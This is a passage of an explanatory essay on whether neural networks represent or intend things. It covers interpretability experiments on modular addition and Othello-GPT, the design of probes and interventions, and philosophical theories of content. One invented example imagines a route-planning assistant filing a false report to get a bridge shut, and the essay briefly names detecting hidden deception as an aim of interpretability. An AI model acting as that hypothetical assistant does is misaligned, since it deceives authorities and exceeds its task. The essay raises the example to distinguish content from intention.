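# When a neural network can be said to represent or intend something

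## What it means to describe a network in human terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Those numbers and the arithmetic on them describe the network completely. People still describe networks in the words they use for one another, saying that a language model "knows" that Paris is in France, "thinks" the user is a beginner, or "intends" to deceive its tester. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what makes such descriptions true of anything, including brains. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, now report such descriptions as findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists detecting intents that a model's outputs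 hide, such as deception, as one of the jobs that most need mechanistic methods. Whether a method has detected an intent depends on what it means for a network to have one.

The easiest place to start is a network so small that researchers have worked out nearly everything that goes on in it.

### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. To add modulo 113 is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1 (an example from *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

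The network takes two numbers and an equals sign and outputs 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Each number is encoded as an arbitrary label, a row of 113 slots with one filled, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. For thousands of passes, the network got the training pairs right and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network's internals to find out what caused it.

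The network's input matrix places each number on a circle. At frequency 14, one of the frequencies the network uses, adding 1 to the number moves the point 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. After subtracting whole turns, 100 lands at 140.2 degrees and 20 at 172.0 degrees. The network holds each point as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.768, 0.640) for 100 and (−0.990, 0.139) for 20.

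The middle layers then combine the two pairs according to a pair of school identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For this sum the result is (0.672, −0.741), the point at 312.2 degrees, which is the position of 7 on the circle. The final matrix gives each candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its position and this point, so 7 gets the maximum score of 1.

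The number 15 sits only about three degrees from 7, so it scores 0.998, almost as high as 7. The network separates them by running the same procedure at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. At frequency 35, the number 15 lies almost opposite 7 and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 7 totals 5 and 15 totals about 1.4. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but the effect is the same.

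Nanda and colleagues backed this account with several checks. Five cosine terms explain 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. In the network's main hidden layer, 433 of the 512 units each closely follow a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while deleting everything except those five cut it by 70 per cent. Four more training runs from different random starting points produced the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

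"Nearly everything" needs qualifying because the 2023 analysis described what went into the hidden layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed this out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each unit in that layer can only take a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. For a closely related type of network, Yip and colleagues showed that each unit in effect supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates an integral whose value is the required cosine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gave an end-to-end account of two-layer networks on the same task, from the course of training to the finished model.

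### Whether it represents numbers, or tries to add

The description above uses coordinates, products and sums, and doesn't need the words "represents" or "tries". But Nanda and colleagues write that certain directions "represent" a cosine and that the model "figures out how to generalize", and Zhong and colleagues credit their networks with "a clever way to compensate" for a weak spot. Removing these phrases would leave every equation and deletion experiment unchanged, so one could conclude that they add nothing to the explanation.

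At least one human term, "represents", is useful for explaining what a network does. Going by the sizes that Nanda and colleagues give, their network has a little over 220,000 trained numbers. A complete list of those numbers would not show anyone how the network adds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about large models: a complete mathematical description would be useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The account in terms of angles does explain something, because it matches points to numbers. One point goes with 100, another with 20, and the combined point goes with their sum. Without that correspondence, the account would describe points moving around circles but give no reason why the movements should yield correct answers. "Represents" is a reasonable name for whatever role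 the correspondence plays.

The case for "tries" is weaker. The training procedure pushed the network towards correct addition by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to lower the error. The finished network runs once from input to output and stops. No step compares the answer with a target or changes when the answer is wrong. When Nanda and colleagues deleted a key frequency, the errors went up and stayed up. A person who was trying to add and lost their usual method would start counting on their fingers. So "it is trying to add" seems to describe the training, or the researchers, better than it describes the network. Some philosophers would disagree, because they attribute goals to any system whose behaviour is easiest to predict by assuming it has them.

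### What researchers can measure

Arguments about larger networks rely on a small set of technical terms, some of which already have an instance in the adding network.

**Weights** are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. **Activations** are the numbers the network computes while it handles one input. For 100 + 20, the pair (0.672, −0.741) comes from the activations, and the matrices that produce it consist of weights. In a language model, the activations at each layer and each word are a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, which is why they speak of directions in activation space.

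A **feature** is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers treat as one meaningful variable. They would have preferred to work with single units, but these often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, though Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. They define a feature as something whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with that concept. A feature that meets both conditions may not be the only one for its concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may also encode refusal.

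A **probe** is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. They might collect activations from thousands of sentences, label each sentence by grammatical tense, and test whether the probe can predict the label. If it can, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond, where good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't represent it.

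In an **intervention**, researchers deliberately change an internal state to see what changes downstream. Deleting a frequency from the adding network was an example. In language models, researchers also add a direction to the activations to strengthen a feature, or replace some activations with others. An intervention can provide evidence that a state affects the output, which a probe does not.

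A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that re-expresses the activations of the first as a few active features out of a very large set. It turns an activation list h into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the rebuilding step. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the λ term pushes most entries of z to zero. A probe needs a researcher to name the property in advance; a sparse autoencoder doesn't, so it suits a search for features nobody thought to look for. Labels come afterwards, when a person or another model inspects the inputs that make an entry large and guesses what they share. The tool has known defects. In a badly tuned autoencoder, between 10 and 50 per cent of the entries hardly ever become active, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features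 it extracts may play no causal role in the original network, or be illusory.

### Smolensky's subconceptual level

Describing a network in human terms assumes that something inside it corresponds to things people can name. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a reason to doubt this in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), written when "connectionism" was the usual name for modelling the mind with neural networks. He claimed that a network's units lie at a "subconceptual" level, below the concepts people use to describe a task. A human concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. On his account, the system's exact laws apply to the units, and a description in terms of concepts is always approximate.

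His best-known illustration from those years involves coffee. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, such as a brown liquid with curved sides, rather than coffee in general. Coffee in a can or on a tree would leave a different remainder. On this view, a network need not have one fixed pattern that means coffee in every context.

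The adding network supports Smolensky's view of units. Forty-four of its hidden units follow frequency 14, and the activation of each rises and falls in waves as the inputs change. None of them represents 7, or the sum. But researchers can describe the network compactly and accurately using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Research on features rests on the same hope, that directions might match concepts where single units don't. Smolensky's worry then applies to the directions too. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural description in human language.

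### Vehicle, content and attitude

The word "feature" is ambiguous, and this causes confusion. A philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper uses "features" in one passage to mean parts of the network, connected by weights, and in another to mean parts of a dog, such as its head. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction that philosophers already use. The *vehicle* is the internal state that represents something, and the *content* is what that state is about, or what it represents as being the case.

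An invented example shows the difference between vehicle and content, and why a further notion is needed. Suppose a route-planning assistant built on a language model processes a traffic report, and one direction in its activations becomes strongly active. That activity is the vehicle. Suppose its content is that the bridge is closed. If the bridge is in fact open, the state misrepresents the situation. The content alone doesn't determine how the assistant treats it. The assistant might treat the closure as a fact and send drivers another way, as a premise of a short story that the user asked for, or as a result to bring about by filing a false report to get the bridge shut. The content is the same in all three cases, but only the third is cause for alarm. Philosophers call such stances towards a proposition *propositional attitudes*, with belief, desire and intention as the standard cases.

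*Intentionality* is easily confused with *intention*. Intentionality, a medieval term that Franz Brentano revived in 1874, means being about something. A belief that it is raining has intentionality, and so does a fear of dogs. An intention is much narrower. It is a commitment to bring something about that guides what the system does next. In all three versions the assistant has a state about the bridge, but only in the one with the false report might it also have an intention. Similarly, a model that summarises a spy novel presumably has internal states about deceiving people, but detecting those states with a probe does not show that the model is planning to deceive anyone.

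### Three questions that need separate answers

A sentence like "the network represents the sum" can conflate three questions: whether a state represents anything, what it represents, and what attitude the system takes to that content.

Whether an internal state represents something depends on how strictly the word "represent" is used. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it. In the loosest usage, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter usages require that the system could use the information, or that it does use it. The adding network is a good candidate even under the strictest usage, because its accuracy drops sharply when researchers remove the ten directions.

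It is less clear what those directions represent. They could represent numbers or the positions of a wheel with 113 notches, which follows the same arithmetic. Turning the wheel by 100 notches and then by 20 leaves it 7 notches from where it started. The network's inputs are arbitrary labels, so nothing inside it marks them as numbers. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in the brain. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch borders a dark one. If correlation is all that counts, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture all at once. Theories of content are attempts to say which candidate is right and why.

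Answering the other two questions may not settle the question of attitude. For example, someone could be certain that the adding network's states represent numbers and still find no belief or aim in it.

Disputes over any of these questions can stall in two ways. An interpretation is *underdetermined* when the available evidence does not settle which of several candidates is right, although there may be a fact that would. It is *indeterminate* when there is no such fact.

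Zhong and colleagues trained networks similar to Nanda's and found that some used a different procedure. Instead of adding angles, these networks average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answer depends on which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence the name "pizza". Correct answers underdetermine which procedure a network uses, but measurements inside the network can distinguish the two. The two inputs affect a score alike in the pizza procedure, but generally affect it differently in the clock procedure. On a scale where 100 per cent means perfectly alike, Zhong's pizza network measured 99 per cent and the clock network 33.

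Even here, the description depends on the level one picks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two implementations of a single abstract algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. This is compatible with measurements that distinguish the two implementations. It is harder to decide whether the network represents numbers or notches on a wheel, because no measurement inside it would favour either description. Facts about its training or use may favour one, in which case the answer was underdetermined only by the network's internals. If they don't, the answer is indeterminate, and the rule-following argument in philosophy may imply the same about people who add.

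## When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers often use "representation" as another word for an activation, so every network has representations by definition. This causes problems only when someone offers an explanation such as "the model got this sentence wrong because it took a noun for a verb". That explanation can be true only if some state in the model stood for the word's part of speech, and stood for it wrongly. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford University, took three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and paired each with an experiment to test it. Under these conditions, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do its task, and if the state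 could misrepresent the property.

### Carrying information

Harding cuts the network at some layer. Everything before the cut turns an input s into a list of activations h(s), and everything after it turns h(s) into an output. Let Z be the property of interest, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The activations carry information about Z to the extent that knowing them reduces uncertainty about Z. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

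I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, or the average uncertainty about its value, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly for a large network, but a probe gives an upper limit, because its expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z. The test for this condition is therefore to train a probe and check whether it predicts Z well on new inputs.

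It is an easy test to pass. Take a made-up network that sorts pictures into squares and circles. It has two hidden units. One copies the colour of the picture (1 for red, 0 for blue) and the other copies the shape (1 for a square, 0 for a circle). The output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

where h₁ is the colour unit and h₂ the shape unit. If red and blue are equally common, h₁ carries one full bit about colour, the most there is. A probe that answers "red" whenever h₁ is above 0.5 is never wrong. But h₁ has an outgoing weight of zero, so the output would be the same whatever value it took. Anyone who concluded from the probe that the network sorts pictures partly by colour would be mistaken.

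*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested trained models against a list of requirements for having a concept. The models met several of the requirements but failed the causal ones. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) found that researchers had taken good probe performance as a sign of several different things, including the quality of the activations and how easy the information is to extract.

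### Control tasks

A probe's score can mislead in another way, because a probe with enough capacity may learn the property itself instead of reading it off the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose the real task is to label words by part of speech. For the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same in every sentence. "Waltzes" might always count as an adverb and "room" as a preposition. Nothing about English connects the words with these labels, so a probe that gets them right has presumably memorised them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

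selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Barez and colleagues write that if the difference is small, researchers can't tell whether the probe has found the structure they were looking for. Hewitt and Liang found that when identifying parts of speech, simple linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer, and more selective.

The check assumes that activations can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged this after a new type of probe scored 74 per cent on the control task and 94 per cent on the real one. By selectivity, the new probe was the worst in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The control labels depend only on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so the labels may be easy to recover from them. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum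 Description Length* (2020), replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising labels one by one takes many bits, so this measure penalises it.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them around a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores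 1.

But a control task would not reveal the problem with the colour unit. If researchers gave each picture in a large set a random label, a probe on h₁ would do little better than chance at predicting the labels, so its selectivity for colour would be high. Selectivity helps to show that the information is in the activations, and the colour unit does contain information about colour.

### Testing for use

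To test whether a network uses the information, Harding proposes an intervention that makes the state less informative about Z and leaves it otherwise unchanged. If a is the edit and g is a probe, then for every input s the edit has to satisfy

H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

This means that a probe for Z is less certain after the edit than before. For every other property Y, the edit should leave the probe's answer roughly as it was:

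D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The network uses the information on that input if its output then gets worse in the way one would expect from losing Z.

It matters whether the output changes in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring each closer to 50 per cent. If the edit instead makes the model favour "was" over "were" by 99 to 1, the output has changed, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. Harding would take this unexpected change as a sign that the edit had disturbed some other property.

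The colour unit fails the test. Setting h₁ to 0.5 for every picture removes the information the probe uses and leaves the information about shape intact, but it doesn't change the output.

In a large network, it is harder to be sure that an edit has removed the information. Nobody knows how the later layers read it, so Harding requires the edit to defeat every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. In practice, researchers train several probes. One method trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes fail. A non-linear probe may still recover the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. If a second copy survives, the output can stay the same even though the network depends on the information. Deletion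 can also remove too much, because the same units often carry several features.

### Testing for misrepresentation

On the philosopher Fred Dretske's influential account, a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is raining. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that this rules out error. Representations are supposed to help explain mistakes as well as successes, so carrying information is not enough. Harding's third condition is that the state could in principle misrepresent the property.

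The test again uses an edit, but this time the edit moves the probe's answer towards the truth. If p_Z(s) is the correct label for input s, then

D(p_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D(p_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

with other properties unchanged as before. The state misrepresented Z on that input if the output now improves in the expected way. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would edit the state so that probes report a noun, then check whether the model gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it doesn't, the mistake probably has some other cause, or the state is in a different layer.

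Harding's tests for use and error both measure how well the system does its task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using the map. Taking it away might not make their navigation any worse, so a test that looks only for worse performance could miss the use. Yetman appeals instead to robust behaviour, which small changes in circumstances do not disrupt. His four conditions are that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He regards these as jointly sufficient for representation and does not include the possibility of error among them.

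### A network that plays Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind, slightly older than Harding's paper, uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out the legal moves therefore requires knowing the colours of discs across the board, which depend on the whole game so far.

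*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. Each move was an arbitrary label for one of 60 squares (the other four are full from the start), and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from championship games, of which the researchers had about 140,000, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time and the random-game version's 0.01 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the model hadn't memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. The error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

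They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were inaccurate, and only slightly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. Probes with a hidden layer were far more accurate, but only on the trained network.

| Probe | Labels | Network | Lowest error in any layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 26.7% | Li and colleagues |
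| Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained on random games | 20.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden layer | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 25.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden layer | Black, white, empty | Trained on championship games | 9.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden layer | Black, white, empty | Trained on random games | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |

These results leave open whether the probes computed the board themselves. An easily written program can derive the board from the list of moves, so a powerful probe might be able to do the same from activations that only record the moves. The probes did badly on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this because that network also preserves part of the record. Interventions are a better test because they do not depend on what the probe can compute.

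Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different board. If x is the activation list, B′ is the altered board and L is the probe's loss when B′ is the right answer, each step was

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. In each test they changed a single square, for example from white to black, and compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted a mistake for every illegal move among the predictions and every legal move missing from them. Without the edit, there were on average 2.68 mistakes per position. With it, there were 0.12. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

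Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. The poor results had suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the direction that corresponds to black on one move corresponds to white on the next, and a linear probe for "black" works poorly. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an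 average of 0.02 mistakes.

Othello-GPT meets the first two of Harding's conditions about as clearly as any trained network. The edits also bear on misrepresentation, because the edited state represents a disc as black when it is white in the actual game, and the model then predicts moves that are illegal in that game. Harding's test involves correcting an error, and the researchers introduced one instead, but the edits still show that the state can be wrong and that this leads to wrong output.

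### How orderly the board model is

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the model can find the legal moves without first working out its full internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be good enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions at that stage, with an average of 0.112 mistakes against 1.988 without the edit. The model seems to combine more than one way of finding legal moves.

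Othello-GPT also computes its internal board through many separate calculations. Researchers who analyzed the model in 2024 found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and their best guess was that the model had no single compact algorithm for updating the board. A comment on their post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggested that this might be close to the best the architecture allows. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and Othello-GPT's eight are far too few to replay a 60-move game one move at a time.

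Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board, and the models had learned similar board features, so the finding is not limited to one network. Harding's conditions don't require a network to calculate the board state in a tidy way. A person can have an accurate idea of where the furniture is without having worked it out by any single method. The untidiness does count against the stronger claim that the model has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form people use to write them down.

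### When an edit creates the use it was meant to find

An edit can put a network into a state that would never occur otherwise, and the later layers may then do something they never normally do. A change to the two-unit network shows how. Suppose its output is now

y = h₂ + max(0, h₁ − 1)

For any real picture, h₁ is either 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and colour still makes no difference. But if a researcher strengthens "red" by pushing h₁ up to 3, the output rises by 2. The edit has created a connection that no real picture would activate, so the result would wrongly suggest that the network uses colour.

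Researchers can avoid this by using only values that the network produces itself. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) describes one way to do this, called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace the activations at one location in the first run with those from the same location in the second, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In the example, a swap can only set h₁ to 0 or 1, so the output stays the same and the false result disappears. Harding sees two difficulties with swaps. They need pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, which are hard to find outside simple cases. They also assume that the network's state on the second input represents that input correctly, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

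When swapping isn't practical, researchers can compare an edit with random edits of the same size. If the random edits disrupt the output just as much, the original result is weak evidence about the property. Keeping edits small and looking at their effect on the next layer also helps, because odd behaviour can build up over many layers. Harding's requirement that the output change in the expected way is another safeguard. In the example, an output of 3 for a red square fails this requirement because the network never otherwise gives that number, and it represents neither a more confident "square" nor a shift towards "circle".

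The Othello edits were not swaps, and half of the boards in Li's tests could not occur in a real game, so the worry about unfamiliar states applies to them. But the probes had learned only the colours of squares, and the editing procedure used no information about which moves were legal. If the edits had only pushed the model into an unfamiliar state, it would be hard to explain why its predictions closely matched the rules of Othello on a thousand impossible boards. The close match also suggests that the edits left the model's information about the other squares mostly intact.

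Those edits had to cover several layers. Li and colleagues show one case in which they flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back. The later layers could restore the original colour because they still had access to earlier information about the game. Researchers who edited only one layer might have found no effect and wrongly concluded that the model did not use the board. Interventions can also cause a model to use a state that it otherwise would not.

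### Ramsey's job description challenge

A state that passes these tests may still not be a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain what job it does *as a representation*, beyond passing on the effects of one thing to another, a demand known as the job description challenge. For example, a gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger, and the gun won't fire without it. But it would be odd to say that the pin represents the trigger, because one can explain everything the pin does by saying that the trigger moves it and it strikes the cartridge. Yetman quotes Ramsey's 2017 complaint that people now apply "representation" to almost any causal step between a network's input and output, which Ramsey calls "an utterly vacuous outlook".

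A thermostat is a good test of whether Harding's conditions meet the challenge. In an old-fashioned one, a two-metal strip bends as the room gets warmer, and at 20 degrees it breaks a circuit and turns the heating off. The strip's shape carries information about the room's temperature. The thermostat uses that information, because clamping the strip in one position would leave the heating permanently on or off. The strip can also be wrong. A lamp next to it may make it bend as it would in a room at 25 degrees when the room is at 16, and the heating will stay off. Bending the strip back to the correct shape turns the heating on again, which is the improvement that Harding's test requires.

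A thermostat therefore passes all three tests, at least if the strip is about the room's temperature. If the strip is about its own temperature, the lamp causes no error, and choosing between these readings is a question about content. The thermostat also seems to meet Yetman's four conditions, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees through draughts and changes in the weather. One could accept this result and say that thermostats represent temperature in a very simple way. Ramsey would presumably reply that the strip is a relay, like the firing pin. Harding allows for this reply by calling the conditions "important building blocks" of a theory of representation, but suggests that researchers can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

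Ramsey's challenge is easier to meet for states that work like maps. The distances between points on a road map match the distances between towns, so a traveller can use the map to plan a route nobody has driven before. An explanation of how the traveller reached the destination has to mention this match. Many philosophers think the best candidates for representations in the brain work the same way, with relations among the parts of a state mirroring relations among the things it stands for.

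By this standard, Othello-GPT's board state is a better candidate for a representation than the thermostat's state. It has 64 parts, and the effect of changing one depends on the others, so flipping a disc can make some moves legal and others illegal. The model's predictions follow these relations even on boards that could not have appeared in its training, much as the traveller can follow a new route. As with the adding network, the correspondence between the state and what it stands for explains why the outputs are right, which a list of causes alone would not.

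The difference from the thermostat is probably one of degree. The thermostat's strip bends further as it warms, so its shapes have the same order as the temperatures, and one could call that a one-dimensional map. But the strip cannot combine one reading with another. If representation begins here, there may be no sharp line between a relay and a map, and states may differ only in how much of the system's behavior their structure explains.

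## What a representation is about

Whether a lamp can make a thermostat's metal strip misrepresent anything depends on what the strip is about. A *metasemantics* is a theory of what gives a state or word its content. Philosophers developed several such theories to explain how brains can represent anything, and these have conflicting implications for neural networks even in a very simple case.

### A unit that fires for dogs

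Suppose researchers test one unit of a network that labels photographs "dog" or "horse". They use 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of horses, including 50 of horses in poor light. The unit fires for 980 of the dogs, 40 of the horses in poor light, and nothing else. The researchers then find that these 1,020 photographs share a rough, mottled fur texture that the others lack. Most dogs' coats produce this texture, and so does a horse's smooth coat when the picture is dark and grainy.

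The unit could represent dogs, dogs or horses in poor light, or the texture. If the unit were a detector for each of these in turn, its score would be:

| Candidate content | Photographs that fit it | Wrong responses by the unit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,000 | 60 | 97.0% |
| Dog or horse in poor light | 1,050 | 30 | 98.5% |
| Fur texture in the picture | 1,020 | 0 | 100% |

If a state's content were whatever it correlates with best, the unit would represent the texture, and firing for a horse would never be a mistake. Even without the texture, we could remove any mistake by adding its cause to the content with an "or". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) give a similar example in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, in which a horse in bad light triggers the brain state that dogs normally trigger. A theory of content has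 to explain why this state misrepresents the horse as a dog instead of correctly representing it as a dog-or-horse.

A related problem is deciding which link in the causal chain a unit represents. A dog reflects light, a sensor turns the light into pixel values, and the pixels determine the activations of each layer in turn. The unit carries information about every one of these links. The correlation usually gets stronger closer to the unit, and it is perfect for the layer just before, which determines the unit's activation exactly. If a unit represented whatever it correlated with best, every unit would therefore represent the previous layer rather than anything like a dog.

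Harding's tests don't settle what a unit represents, because the researcher has to choose the property before applying them. Suppose a network answers "dog" for a dark photograph of a horse, but "horse" when the unit is switched off. If the chosen property is being a dog, switching the unit off corrected a misrepresentation, but if it is the texture, there was no misrepresentation to correct.

### Causes and information

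Under Dretske's strict 1981 condition, a signal carries the information that something is a dog only if the probability that it is a dog, given the signal and background conditions, is 1. For the unit, that probability is 980/1,020, or about 0.96. The probability that it is either a dog or a horse in poor light is 1, so by this standard the unit carries the information that it is one or the other.

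Dretske avoided this result by appealing to a learning period. Suppose all the training photographs were well lit, so that the unit fired only for dogs. Its content would then be *dog*, and later firings for horses would be errors. Fodor objected that nobody can say exactly when learning ends, and that a horse in poor light would have made the unit fire during the learning period too, if one had been shown. The first objection is weaker for networks than for people, since developers usually stop changing the weights on a known date, but the second still applies. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, adds that a system needs much of the right causal organisation before it can learn to use an indicator, so the learning period presupposes part of what it should explain.

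Fodor's own theory relies on a difference between the two causal links. Horses set the unit off only because dogs do, while dogs would set it off even if horses didn't. Retraining the network could test this. If researchers trained the unit to ignore dogs, it would presumably ignore dark horses as well, but if they trained it to ignore dark horses, it could still fire for dogs. On this theory, the unit therefore represents *dog*, and its responses to horses are errors.

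The same reasoning applies to the texture. Dogs activate the unit only because they produce the texture, and the texture would activate it even if no dog produced it. Fodor replies that, in people, dogs cause the thought of a dog through many different patterns of stimulation. Someone might think of a dog after seeing its shape, hearing its bark, or noticing a lead in the hall. A network that took in pictures, sound and text might have a unit that dogs could activate in as many ways. Dogs activate the unit in the example only through the texture, so on Fodor's theory it seems to be a texture detector.

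### What training selected the unit for

Teleosemantic theories start from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed them on, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Likewise, a state can have the function of carrying information about dogs and sometimes fail to do so, so these theories allow for representations that are wrong.

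In a network, training plays the part of natural selection. For each photograph, the loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If a is the unit's activation and w is one of its incoming weights, training changes w by

Δw = −η (∂L/∂a)(∂a/∂w)

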